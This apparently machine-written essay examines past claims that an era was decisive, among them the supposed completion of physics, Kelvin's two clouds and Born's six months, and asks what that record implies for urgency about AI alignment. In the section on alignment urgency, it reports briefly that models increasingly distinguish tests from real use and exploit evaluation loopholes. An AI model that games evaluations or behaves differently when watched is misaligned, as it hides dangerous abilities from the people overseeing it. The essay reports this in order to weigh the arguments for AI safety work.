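# Beliefs that the present era is decisive, and what their record implies for urgency about AI alignment

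## What people claim when they call their own era decisive

People in many periods have believed that their own generation was decisive. Ministers have believed this about the future of empires, physicists about the completion of physics, and campaigners about whether humanity would survive nuclear weapons. Others have believed that their generation would build a machine that thinks. Some researchers now argue that the next few years of artificial intelligence (AI) development will shape the whole human future, and that safety work therefore cannot wait. Sceptics reply that earlier generations felt just as sure. That reply is hard to judge without knowing what the earlier generations claimed, because "this is the decisive time" can mean several different things.

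In the third century BC, Li Si, an adviser at the court of Qin in China, urged his king to conquer the rival states at once, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages." He said Qin could defeat them easily now, but if the king waited, they would recover and form an alliance, and then no ruler, however virtuous, could take their lands. The philosopher William MacAskill quotes the speech in a footnote to *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) as an example of salience bias, the tendency to overrate events because they are close at hand and easy to see.

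Li Si is an awkward example of error, though. According to *The Qin Dynasty* (Eno 2010), no turning point in Chinese history was more decisive than Qin's conquest of the other states between 230 and 221 BC. The structures that Qin set up organised Chinese political life until 1911. The dynasty itself lasted only fifteen years, although the First Emperor wanted his successors numbered down to the ten-thousandth generation. Li Si's deadline also looks doubtful. He reached Qin in 247 BC and the conquest began in earnest seventeen years later, so if he gave the speech early in his career there, the opportunity stayed open for years.

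Alexander Hamilton (1787) was more careful in *The Federalist 1*, which urged New Yorkers to adopt the new Constitution of the United States. He reported a common remark that Americans would decide whether societies can establish good government "from reflection and choice" or must always depend on "accident and force". "If there be any truth in the remark", he wrote, a wrong decision would deserve to count as "the general misfortune of mankind". He openly said that this idea would add philanthropy to patriotism as a motive. Both men wanted their audience to do something, and an advocate has reason to call the moment unique whether it is or not.

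### Four claims that people run together

Four claims hide in this kind of talk.

- A completion claim is the claim that a science is almost finished and only details remain. A physicist of the 1890s who expected nothing more from the subject than extra decimal places was making one.
- An imminence claim is the claim that a great breakthrough will come within the speaker's generation. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made one in January 2025 when he said, in a passage that the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, quotes, that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
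- A peril claim is the claim that the present generation faces an unusual danger of catastrophe. Ord made one in 2020 when he put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at one in six by 2100.
- A hinge claim is the claim that people alive now can affect the long-run future more than people at almost any other time. Derek Parfit's remark that we live "during the hinge of history" gave it its name.

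Li Si and Hamilton were both making something close to a hinge claim, Li Si about the world he knew and Hamilton about self-government.

People understandably blend the four claims, since in the most dramatic scenarios several come true at once. In passages of *Superintelligence* (2014) that MacAskill quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave human-level machine intelligence a fair chance of arriving by mid-century (imminence), allowed for outcomes as bad as human extinction (peril), and suggested that the goals of the first superintelligence might determine what becomes of all the resources humanity could ever reach (hinge).

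But none of the four claims implies any other. Anatomists finished the list of human bones long ago, and doing so did not determine the long-run future. Anyone who predicted in 1961 that people would walk on the Moon within the decade was right about an imminent breakthrough, but the landing gave nobody special control over later centuries, so far as one can tell. An era can also matter enormously without endangering the species. MacAskill mentions the formation of the world religions as a moment that might prove to have been unusually influential.

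The most important distinction is between peril and hinge. High risk gives the living special influence only if they can reduce it, as MacAskill points out, and only if the risk later falls. If the chance of extinction were one in six in every century, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries, and a generation that removed all of its own century's risk would be protecting a short future. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that across a range of models, high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for working to reduce it. The case recovers if the present is a time of perils, a limited period of high extinction risk after which the risk falls permanently, but that claim needs its own evidence.

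Whether an era counts as decisive can also depend on what people knew at the time. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the entire human future but could not have known it. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned effort into expected good.

This limits what a list of past mistakes can prove. A century of premature claims that physics was nearly complete gives little reason to doubt a warning about nuclear war, because the two kinds of claim rest on different evidence.

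### The argument that alignment work cannot wait

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, without causing harm. It is difficult partly because developers train a modern system, adjusting a huge number of internal values until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They then have to find out how it behaves. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The resulting model may do what people want, or it may produce whatever looks good to a rater, and tests do not always show which. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often, and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could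 go unnoticed before release.

Few people would object to alignment work as such. The urgency argument adds a deadline. It has four premises, marked here according to whether the history of earlier claims could bear on them:

1. Powerful AI may come soon. (History bears on this directly.)
2. The first form it takes may fix much of what follows. (History bears on this in part.)
3. Work done now lowers the risk. (History bears on this only slightly.)
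4. The same work done later would be too late. (History bears on this directly.)

If all four hold, then alignment work, or restrictions on AI that buy time for it, must come now.

"Powerful AI may come soon" is an imminence claim, and the obvious comparison is with earlier forecasts of thinking machines. If those forecasts have a poor record, that would count more against a new forecast the narrower it is. Ord gives a median date of 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect powerful AI early, gives a median of 2030 for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval extends past 2050. A history of missed dates counts far more against Amodei's two-year window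 than against Ord's distribution, which already allows for a century of delay. The premise also requires only a serious chance that powerful AI will arrive early.

The premise about AI's first form draws on the idea of value lock-in, a point after which the values of whoever holds power persist indefinitely. A weaker version, in which early decisions are hard to reverse, would also support the premise. Forethought, a nonprofit research group, expects on its page *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* that AI-driven research would force a rapid series of such decisions. History offers some evidence here because founders have often hoped to fix the future, and the evidence from the Qin is mixed. The dynasty, which the emperor cared about most, collapsed almost at once, but the script and centralised administration that Li Si promoted shaped China for two thousand years. Unlike any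 emperor, a regime with AI officials could keep replacing them with copies of one loyal model, and there is no precedent from which to estimate how long it would last.

Whether present work lowers the risk depends mostly on how well today's methods carry over to later systems, which is a technical question. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Past warnings help a little, mainly by showing how hard it is to judge whether a warning was right. Without close study, a self-defeating warning, which fails to come true because people acted on it, looks just like a false alarm.

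*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the international obligation to regulate AI, gives one common reason for the deadline. In a "fast takeoff", an AI system would go from below human intelligence to far above it in months or even minutes, so people would have very little time to work out how to control it unless they had done so in advance. The paper grants that such a takeoff may be unachievable. Ord gives a reason that doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. He argues that the uncertainty about dates will probably last until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be left.

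Even if some of the work has a deadline, the rest may not. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, finds that some kinds of labour are worth more early and others later. He favours an early emphasis on choosing a direction and building up the field. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also ask which preparations people can put off. Earlier generations announced deadlines too, and in many cases one can check whether the opportunity to act really ended.

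Someone can think AI is very dangerous and still reject the deadline. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2021 essay by Alex Flint in four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, profit-driven and uncoordinated deployment adds to the risk, and prudence demands precaution. These premises do not imply that precautions adopted ten years from now would come too late. Showing that such precautions would still come in time would refute the urgency argument but not Flint's.

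Longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority, often name AI as this century's leading existential risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about such speculative threats may make work on poverty, global health or climate change more attractive.

### How a track record enters a probability

Suppose a doctor tests a patient for a disease that one person in 1,000 has. The test detects 99% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. If the patient tests positive, the chance that they are ill is only about 2%. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 4,995 also test positive. So 99 of the 5,094 people who test positive are ill.

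The set of cases with which the doctor compares the patient, here the general population, is the reference class. The frequency of the disease in that set is the base rate. (For claims about an era, the base rate is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true.) The probability the doctor gives to illness before seeing the result is the prior, and the probability after counting the result is the posterior. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more likely a positive result is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Here it is 99% divided by 5%, or about 20. The rule that connects them is simplest in odds:

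posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds of illness are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 20 gives about 1 to 50, which is the 2% again.

A second positive result, if its errors were independent of the first's, would multiply the odds by 20 again and raise the probability to about 28%. Evidence can overcome a low base rate, but it takes a lot. MacAskill cites an estimate that a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a convention that treats a factor of 100 as "decisive".

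The choice of reference class can matter as much as the test. If the patient comes from a clinic where one visitor in 20 has the disease, the probability that the patient has it after the same single positive result is about 51%.

A sincere conviction that one's own era is decisive works rather like the positive test. Its strength as evidence depends on how often people felt the same conviction in eras that were not decisive. If thoughtful people feel it in nearly every generation, its Bayes factor is close to 1 and it should hardly change anyone's view of whether their era is decisive. Other evidence, such as measurements of what AI systems can do, has to be weighed separately.

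Choosing a reference class is harder here than in a clinic. One could compare the claim about AI with every announcement that an era was decisive, only with forecasts of thinking machines, or only with warnings about technologies that can kill on a vast scale, and the base rates may differ widely. A collection of memorable quotations won't supply a base rate either, because it can leave out the losing side. Li Si's speech, for example, comes from the Qin court, which won. Ministers in the states that Qin destroyed may well have told their own kings that the moment would never return, and a fair count would have to include them.

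## Mathematics and physics declared nearly finished, 1750 to 1911

Claims that a field is nearly finished are famous for failing. The usual example is false. Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the nineteenth century, did not announce in 1900 that physics had nothing new left to discover. Other examples are genuine, and some of the earliest concern mathematics.

### Mathematics as an exhausted mine

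The French philosopher Denis Diderot, in *Pensées sur l'interprétation de la nature* (1753–54), predicted that within a hundred years Europe would not have three great geometers, a word that then covered mathematicians in general. He expected the science to stop where the Bernoullis, Euler, d'Alembert and a few others had left it. Their works would last like the pyramids, as evidence of what people had once been able to achieve.

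Diderot based his forecast mainly on what draws people to a science and how useful it is, rather than on a shortage of theorems. He argued that a new science attracts many people because society honours inventors. As the science advances, only exceptional people still win honour in it, so newcomers go elsewhere, and only a few geniuses and some people who do it for a living remain. He also thought that usefulness limits every study, and that it would limit experimental physics in a few centuries and geometry very soon. He considered the objects of geometry no more real than those of a card game. Diderot was also campaigning for the change he forecast. He believed that abstract science had occupied the best minds for too long, and he announced "a great revolution in the sciences" that would favour natural history and experiment.

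Joseph-Louis Lagrange, one of the best mathematicians alive, wrote to d'Alembert on 21 September 1781 that mathematics was like a mine that was already very deep, and that "unless one discovers new veins", people would sooner or later have to abandon it (quoted in English in Johannes, Shell-Gellasch and Jardine, *Modern Geometry after the End of Mathematics*). He thought physics and chemistry offered richer and easier digging, and that the Academy's chairs of geometry might one day become what chairs of Arabic were in the universities of his time. The writer Bernard Fontenelle had given the same warning in 1699, according to *Mathematics and the Exact Sciences* (Hankins, 2015), and nearly all of Euler's career fell between the two warnings.

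Diderot's hundred years ended in 1854. Gauss, Cauchy, Dirichlet and Weierstrass were all alive then, so the number of great mathematicians alone proved his prediction wrong. That year Bernhard Riemann gave a lecture in Göttingen that described spaces whose curvature varies from place to place. Lobachevsky and Bolyai had already published geometries in which Euclid's parallel postulate fails, and William Rowan Hamilton had published an algebra in which *a* times *b* need not equal *b* times *a*. Set theory followed in the 1870s.

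One of the new fields grew out of Lagrange's own work. Around 1770 he had studied what happens to the formulas for solving equations when the roots are swapped. About sixty years later, Évariste Galois turned that idea into the beginnings of group theory. Lagrange had no way to know how much was left to discover there. People judging whether a science is exhausted rarely do, because the evidence would be ideas that nobody has had yet.

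Diderot's test of usefulness was no more reliable. Riemann's geometry had no practical application for decades before Einstein used it in 1915 to describe gravity.

Diderot's prediction, which gave a date and a number, was wrong. Lagrange's depended on whether mathematicians found new veins, and they did, so nothing in his letter turned out false. Both men feared that people would give up mathematics, which is a little different from thinking it nearly perfect.

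### Jolly's advice to Planck

Max Planck, whose work of 1900 began quantum theory, recalled in a Munich lecture on 1 December 1924 that he had asked his teacher Philipp von Jolly in the mid-1870s about the conditions and prospects of studying physics (Planck 1949, in *Vorträge und Erinnerungen*). Jolly described a highly developed, almost fully mature science, crowned by the discovery that energy is conserved. He thought it would probably soon take its final, stable form. There might still be a speck of dust or a small bubble to examine in one corner or another, he said, but the system as a whole was fairly secure, and theoretical physics was approaching the completeness that geometry had had for centuries.

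Everything known about this conversation comes from Planck, who described it in a lecture half a century later. Jolly had died in 1884. Planck opened the lecture by remarking that physics had hardly ever changed so thoroughly and unexpectedly in fifty years, so a complacent old professor suited his purpose. No diary can settle the matter, because Planck's personal papers burned in the war, according to his memoir of 1946. He added that he would have had to rely on memory alone if he had not written down some recollections earlier. Still, he had no obvious reason to invent the exchange, and a physicist of the 1870s could be expected to treat energy conservation as the crowning achievement of physics.

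Retellings have exaggerated the story. *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (Montambaux, 2026), a study of Kelvin's lecture that also collects the original wording of several such remarks, cites a common version in which Jolly tells Planck not to go into physics at all. In the 1924 lecture, Jolly describes the field but gives no such warning.

People who quote the lecture usually also omit its next lines, where Planck said that physics already had dark spots in Jolly's day. Every attempt to explain the behaviour of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, had failed. Cathode rays, the glowing streams inside an evacuated tube with a voltage across it, posed hard problems for both experimenters and theorists. Jolly also compared physics with geometry, which he treated as finished. That was an unlucky choice, because he made the comparison some twenty years after Riemann's lecture, when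 mathematicians were rebuilding geometry.

### Michelson and the sixth decimal place

The American physicist Albert Michelson provides better evidence, because his words were in print within weeks. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, his speech at the dedication of the University of Chicago's Ryerson Physical Laboratory in July 1894, he said that "most of the grand underlying principles" were probably now firmly established, and that further advances would come chiefly from applying them rigorously. He added that "an eminent physicist" had said the future truths of physics would be found in "the sixth place of decimals".

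People who quote Michelson's remark tend to leave out its opening clause, where he said it was "never safe to affirm" that physics had no marvels in store, perhaps more astonishing than any in the past. That clause and the words "probable" and "most" make the remark a cautious guess. Michelson also had to justify a laboratory full of precision instruments, and he pointed out that two thousand years earlier nobody had needed a division smaller than an inch, while now an error of a thousandth of an inch could ruin an engine. He used the passage again when the University of Kansas opened its own laboratory, according to Today in Science History's *A.A. Michelson Quotes*.

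Nobody knows who the eminent physicist was. Robert Millikan, who was in the audience, guessed Kelvin. Montambaux doubts this and wonders whether it was James Clerk Maxwell, the founder of the modern theory of electromagnetism. In an inaugural lecture at Cambridge in 1871, Maxwell described an opinion that "seems to have got abroad" that physicists would soon have estimated all the great constants and could then only carry them to another decimal place. He went on to reject it, saying that careful measurement had repeatedly prepared the way into new regions of science. Quoting only the first sentence of the passage would make him seem to hold the opinion he rejected. Kelvin made a similar argument that year in a speech quoted in Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes on Discovery*, saying that nearly all the grandest discoveries had been rewards for accurate measurement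 and patient work on numbers.

Michelson's later wording is harder to excuse. In *Light Waves and Their Uses*, a 1903 book based on lectures from 1899, he wrote that the more important fundamental laws and facts of physics "have all been discovered" and that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". He added that most laws have apparent exceptions in extreme cases, and that studying these almost surely leads "not to the overthrow of the law" but to further facts and laws that explain the exception. His best examples were Neptune, which astronomers found through small irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and argon, which Lord Rayleigh found because samples of nitrogen did not weigh quite what they should. He also expected atoms, ether, electricity and gravitation to fall into "a single compact and consistent body" of knowledge, similar to the final theories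 that physicists predicted from 1928 onwards.

Montambaux reads the 1903 passage as an argument for future discovery. That seems half right. Michelson expected discoveries, but he also predicted that the established laws would survive them, and this prediction failed badly. For example, Mercury's orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's law of gravitation can account for, which is the sort of tiny anomaly Michelson told people to look for. Astronomers first searched for an unseen planet to explain this, as they had with Uranus. Einstein instead explained it by replacing Newton's law, a success that Michelson reported in a 1927 book.

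Jolly and Michelson both expected too little change. Their mistakes show that able people at the centre of a field can misjudge its future, but a sceptic about AI can't use them as evidence that experts announce breakthroughs too readily. If anything, the mistakes suggest that experts expect too few breakthroughs.

### What Kelvin said in 1900

Kelvin became the emblem of complacency for supposedly declaring that there is "nothing new to be discovered in physics now", only more and more precise measurement. Oliver Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, reports that the sentence appears nowhere in the lecture of 1900 or in any of Kelvin's other writings. The editor of Today in Science History searched for a printed source and found none, and notes that Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson found no direct evidence either. The physicist Steven Weinberg searched the collected speeches and did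 not find it, although a friend remembered hearing people at Cambridge quote the line in the late 1940s. Books that cite an occasion usually name an address to the British Association in 1900. One suggestion is that somebody attributed a version of Michelson's 1903 sentence to the more famous Kelvin.

Kelvin's actual lecture took place at the Royal Institution in London on 27 April 1900. In the enlarged printed version, *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light*, Kelvin (1901) began with the theory that heat and light are forms of motion, and wrote that its beauty and clearness were "at present obscured by two clouds". The clouds were the motion of the Earth through the ether and a theorem about how molecules share out energy.

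**Motion through the ether.** Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light behaves as a wave and assumed that it needs a medium to travel in, which they called the ether. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and such vibrations can cross the inside of a medium only if the medium resists changes of shape, as a solid does. Physicists therefore had to explain how the Earth could move through such a medium at 30 kilometres per second as it orbits the Sun.

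Perhaps the ether was stiff against light's tiny, very fast vibrations but gave way like a thin fluid to slow things such as planets. Kelvin saw serious objections to this, including the aberration of starlight, a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars that is hard to explain if the Earth drags or stirs the ether near it. Augustin Fresnel and Thomas Young had supposed that ether slips between the atoms of the Earth like wind through a grove of trees. Kelvin answered that this would tear the ether if it were an elastic solid. He proposed that ether and matter can occupy the same space, with each atom only squeezing or thinning the ether inside it. An atom moving steadily at less than the speed of light would then meet no resistance.

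This dealt with aberration nicely, but it meant that ether was streaming through every laboratory at 30 kilometres per second. In 1887 Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect such a stream. They split a beam of light, sent the halves out and back along two arms at right angles, and brought them together so that their waves interfered. If the arms have length *L*, the apparatus moves through the ether at speed *v* along one of them, and light travels through the ether at speed *c*, the round trips take

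along the motion: (2*L*/*c*) ÷ (1 − *v*²/*c*²)

across the motion: (2*L*/*c*) ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

The trip along the motion takes longer by about (*L*/*c*)(*v*²/*c*²). Since *v*/*c* is one ten-thousandth, *v*²/*c*² is one hundred-millionth. Mirrors folded the light path to give arms of about 11 metres. At that length, turning the apparatus through a right angle should have shifted the interference pattern by 0.4 of a fringe. Michelson and Morley measured a shift less than a twentieth as large.

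Kelvin could find no flaw in the idea or execution of the experiment. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had independently suggested that motion through the ether might shorten objects slightly in the direction of travel and so hide the effect. Kelvin mentioned this way out but still judged the cloud "very dense". Einstein removed it in 1905 with special relativity, in which light has the same speed for every steadily moving observer, so there is no ether wind to look for.

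Kelvin spent most of the lecture on the **equipartition theorem**. Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann had argued that the energy of a gas at a steady temperature is shared equally among all the independent ways its molecules can hold energy. Each way gets ½*RT* per mole, where *T* is the temperature and *R* is the gas constant. Each therefore adds ½*R* to the specific heat, which here means the heat needed to warm one mole of the gas by one degree at constant volume.

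A molecule made of two atoms can move in three directions and rotate about two axes perpendicular to the line joining the atoms. It can also vibrate along that line, which counts twice because a vibration has both kinetic and potential energy. Each of these seven ways of holding energy should add *R*/2 to the specific heat, for a total of 7*R*/2. Experiments on most common two-atom gases gave about 5*R*/2, the value expected if the molecules did not vibrate.

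Kelvin's own figures were for *k* − 1, where *k* is the ratio of a gas's specific heat at constant pressure to its specific heat at constant volume. One can calculate *k* from the speed of sound, and *k* − 1 equals *R* divided by the specific heat at constant volume. For a two-atom gas, the theorem gave a *k* − 1 of 2/7, or 0.2857. The measured value for air was 0.406, which corresponds to a specific heat at constant volume of 2.46*R*. The table converts some of Kelvin's other values in the same way.

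| Gas | Atoms per molecule | Specific heat by equipartition | Specific heat from measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air (nitrogen and oxygen) | 2 | 3.5*R* | 2.5*R* |
| Chlorine | 2 | 3.5*R* | 3.1*R* |
| Carbon dioxide | 3 | 6*R* | 3.3*R* |
| Ammonia | 4 | 9*R* | 3.2*R* |

The spectra of gases made the problem worse. Every gas emits light at many separate frequencies, which suggested to Kelvin that its molecules had a great many internal vibrations, each of which should take a share of the energy. A molecule with 117 such vibrations should have a specific heat of 120*R*. Yet mercury vapour, which has many spectral lines, had a specific heat near 3*R*/2, as if its molecules were simple points.

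Specialists already knew of this problem. Maxwell told the Chemical Society in February 1875 that he considered it the greatest difficulty molecular theory had yet faced. Jolly's talk with Planck about how little remained to be done in physics took place within a year or so of that lecture. Rayleigh accepted the theorem, but he wrote in January 1900 that physics needed an escape from the theorem's "destructive simplicity". Under the theorem, the vibration between two bonded atoms had the same energy however stiff the bond.

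Kelvin thought the theorem was false and set out to show it by calculation. His assistant William Anderson worked through more than five thousand collisions by hand. In one test, Anderson followed a particle through 600 straight flights inside a triangle to see whether its energy of motion averaged out equally in all directions. The result was off by about 7%. Kelvin took this as a probable disproof, although he expected another 600 flights to give a different figure. For other tests, the two men needed random numbers. They tried drawing slips of paper from a bowl, but the slips would not mix, so they switched to shuffled cards. Passon notes that specialists in computer simulation now credit Kelvin with the first Monte Carlo simulation of a gas, meaning one that uses random draws.

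The lecture ends with advice to "deny the conclusion" of the equipartition theorem and so lose sight of the cloud at the start of the new century. Montambaux calls the lecture visionary, and its choice of problems was. But Kelvin expected to reject the theorem and keep the mechanical theory of heat. The theorem does follow if molecules obey Newton's mechanics, but physicists later found that Newton's mechanics fails for molecules.

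### How specific heats turned into black-body radiation

The solution for gases grew out of work on glowing bodies. A black body is an object that absorbs all the light that falls on it, and when hot it gives out light whose mix of frequencies depends only on its temperature. In December 1900 Planck derived a formula for that mix by supposing that energy changes hands in portions of size *h*ν, where ν is the frequency and *h* is a new constant. In 1907 Einstein applied the idea to the vibrations of atoms in a solid. If a vibration can hold only whole portions, and if one portion is much larger than the energy that heat typically supplies, the vibration almost never starts. It then takes up no heat. In Einstein's formula a vibration contributes to the specific heat

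*R* × *x*²*e*ˣ / (*e*ˣ − 1)², where *x* = *h*ν / *k*ᴮ*T*

and *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. When *x* is small the contribution is close to *R*, the full equipartition value. When *x* is large it is close to zero.

The same reasoning covers a vibrating molecule. For nitrogen at room temperature, *x* is about 11 and the vibration adds less than a hundredth of *R*, so the total stays close to 5*R*/2. Chlorine has heavier atoms and a weaker bond, so it vibrates more slowly. Its *x* is about 2.7 and the vibration adds a little over half of *R*, which is why chlorine falls between the two values in Kelvin's data.

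Physicists were slow to accept the quantum explanation. In 1911 the industrialist Ernest Solvay brought leading physicists together in Brussels to discuss radiation and quanta. Rayleigh could not attend, but sent a letter urging everyone to think about the two-atom molecule. He found Planck's kind of explanation "truly paradoxical", according to Montambaux, and did not mention Einstein's paper, published four years earlier.

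Most textbooks give a neater account, in which Kelvin's second cloud was black-body radiation itself. In that version, equipartition had led physicists to the "ultraviolet catastrophe", the absurd result that a hot cavity contains infinite energy because the frequency of light has no upper limit, and Planck then introduced quanta to avoid it.

Kelvin spoke in April 1900, before the ultraviolet catastrophe was identified, and did not mention black bodies. Rayleigh first applied equipartition to radiation that June, the full Rayleigh–Jeans law followed in 1905, and Paul Ehrenfest coined the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" in 1911. Planck was worried about the opposite end of the spectrum. The accepted formula, Wien's law, worked well at high frequencies, but measurements in Berlin had begun to depart from it at low frequencies. Planck heard about the latest results over a Sunday meal with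 the experimenter Heinrich Rubens on 7 October 1900, and he presented a better formula twelve days later.

Passon searched Google Scholar for modern textbooks and popular books that quote or describe Kelvin's lecture and found thirteen. All thirteen got something wrong, and twelve of them named black-body radiation as one of the clouds. Several called the clouds "small", a word Kelvin did not use. The physicist David Bohm attributed to Kelvin the Statement that the general outline of physical theory was pretty well settled. One university textbook placed the remarks in Kelvin's Baltimore lectures, which he gave in 1884. These thirteen books cannot give an error rate for textbooks in general, and Passon adds that almost all historical works describe the lecture correctly.

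Montambaux finds the mistake as far back as Louis de Broglie's 1924 doctoral thesis. Equipartition lies behind both problems, so people could easily have confused them. Passon gives another reason the story has lasted, which is that relativity and quantum theory look more dramatic if physicists are said to have thought their science complete apart from two small flaws. Kelvin does not belong in a count of failed claims that a science was complete.

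### X-rays, radioactivity and the electron

Physicists could see that their list of basic facts was incomplete even before relativity and quantum theory. Lorentz (1925) wrote in *Max Planck und die Quantentheorie* that a science had seldom changed so deeply in barely ten years as physics had around 1900. He named X-rays, radioactivity, the Zeeman effect (the splitting of spectral lines by a magnet) and the first knowledge of the electron, which had all come in quick succession.

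Several of these came from research on cathode rays, whose nature was already an open question when Planck was a student. Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with the rays in November 1895 when he noticed a new radiation that passed through flesh and cardboard. In early 1896 Henri Becquerel was testing whether phosphorescent minerals gave out something similar when he found that uranium fogged a wrapped photographic plate even without sunlight. In 1897 J. J. Thomson showed that cathode rays consist of charged particles far lighter than any atom. If Jolly counted cathode rays among his specks and bubbles, a detail he thought minor led physicists to the inside of the atom.

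These discoveries also did not fit very well with the idea that new findings would come from the sixth decimal place. Argon did, since Rayleigh found it by weighing nitrogen with great care, but a fogged photographic plate could be noticed without precise measurement.

These discoveries did not convince everyone that physics was far from finished. A physicist could accept X-rays and electrons as new entities without changing the known laws. Michelson made his strongest claim that physics was nearly complete in lectures he gave in 1899, when all four of Lorentz's examples were already known. Kelvin, at 75, was more curious. To explain the spectral lines of simple gases, he imagined that atoms carry very light satellites. He wondered in print whether these satellites might be the "ions" Thomson had used to explain how X-rays and Becquerel's rays make air conduct electricity.

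### How widespread the belief was

Weinberg, in a passage that Montambaux reprints, maintained that there is plenty of evidence for "a widespread though not universal" complacency in the late nineteenth century, a sense among physicists that their subject was nearly complete. The historian Lawrence Badash, who examined the question in *The Completeness of Nineteenth-Century Science* (1972), also thought the feeling was real, though he considered it mild. Simon Schaffer later studied talk about the end of science as a historical subject in its own right.

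Weinberg's passage includes two witnesses besides Michelson, Jolly and Millikan, and neither is strong. Jolly's remark was reported fifty years later. Millikan remembered that his flatmates in New York in 1894 teased him for sticking to a "finished" and "dead" subject, but they were a medical student and three students of sociology and political science. Their teasing shows how physics looked to outsiders when the social sciences were new and exciting. Maxwell's lecture of 1871 is better evidence in one respect, because he described the opinion while people held it. But he named nobody who did, and he thought it was wrong.

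Passon points out that physicists were disputing the foundations of their field in 1900. Many had given up on mechanical models and wanted to rebuild all of physics on electromagnetism. This suggests that they did not think only more precise measurement remained. Kelvin was the last prominent defender of the mechanical view, and his colleagues regarded him as out of date, so he would have been a poor guide to the general mood even if he had said the famous words attributed to him.

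The historian Richard Staley questions whether there was a single "classical physics" for anyone to call complete. *Rethinking 'Classical Physics'* (Gooday and Mitchell, 2013) sets out his case. Until about 1900, physicists mostly used "classical" for canonical texts, such as Maxwell's treatise on electricity. In the next decade they began applying it to separate branches, as in "classical mechanics". Rayleigh, James Jeans and Einstein all worked with equipartition without calling it classical. In Staley's account, Planck created the idea of classical physics, and of modern physics as its opposite, in his address to the 1911 Solvay conference.

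Gooday and Mitchell accept the history of the word "classical" in the separate branches of physics but dispute how that history ends. When Planck spoke of "classical theory" at Solvay, he had particular branches in mind. Niels Bohr used "classical physics" in his 1922 Nobel lecture without contrasting it with "modern physics". Gooday and Mitchell think the two terms arose separately, over a period that lasted into the 1930s and in ways that differed between countries. Yet they agree with Staley that the unity of classical physics is a later construction. Many working physicists treated the ether as irrelevant to their work, and French experimenters had little interest in grand theory of any kind for decades.

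This weakens the legend considerably. If twentieth-century theorists constructed "classical physics" in retrospect, they probably also made the earlier mood look more uniform than it was. But this doesn't show that nobody held the belief. Michelson wrote that the fundamental laws had all been discovered, a claim that doesn't depend on the term "classical".

Planck's remarks at Solvay may be the best evidence of what leading theorists had expected. He said that mechanics and electrodynamics had succeeded so well wherever physicists applied them that they had seemed likely to explain even the areas open only to statistical methods "without essential modification". These areas included problems that everyone knew to be unsolved, such as black-body radiation, but theorists had been confident that the principles they already had would be enough to solve them. Planck told the conference that "this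 hope has proved illusory".

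## Predictions of a final theory, 1928 to today

By the late 1920s physicists had replaced the principles that had disappointed Planck, and some expected the new ones to complete physics.

### Born's six months

Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, supposedly told visitors to Göttingen in the late 1920s that "physics, as we know it, will be over in six months". The usual source is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who quoted the remark in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge on 29 April 1980, reprinted in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* (Hawking 1994). He gave no reference, and since he was born in 1942, he can't have heard the remark himself. His account is therefore weaker evidence than Planck's memory of Jolly, because Planck heard Jolly directly.

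Other people were talking the same way at about that time. *Visions of Revolutions* (Kragh, 2011) cites the physicist Léon Rosenfeld, who recalled in 1967 that people had told him "physics will be finished" within a few years and that they would then turn to biology. Two late recollections make the mood believable, but they don't establish the six-month figure.

The prediction had better grounds than the remark suggests. In 1928 Paul Dirac had published an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with special relativity. Physicists knew of only one other particle of matter, the proton, and expected a similar equation to govern it, which would have meant that half the work was done.

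Then, in 1932, experimenters found the neutron and the positron, and physicists had to explain the unfamiliar forces that hold a nucleus together. In 1933 Otto Stern's group measured the magnetism of the proton and found it two to three times as strong as an equation like Dirac's would give. The proton is made of quarks, so it is not an elementary particle.

Some of the same physicists soon made the opposite mistake. Kragh writes that Niels Bohr, Dirac, Werner Heisenberg, Wolfgang Pauli and Lev Landau all looked for a revolution as large as the one that had produced quantum mechanics. They led the field but were a minority in it. The quantum theory of electrons and light kept giving infinite answers, and Heisenberg wrote to Pauli about it in 1935, "We know that everything is wrong." Electrons from radioactive nuclei also seemed to be missing some of their energy, and Bohr was ready to give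 up the conservation of energy.

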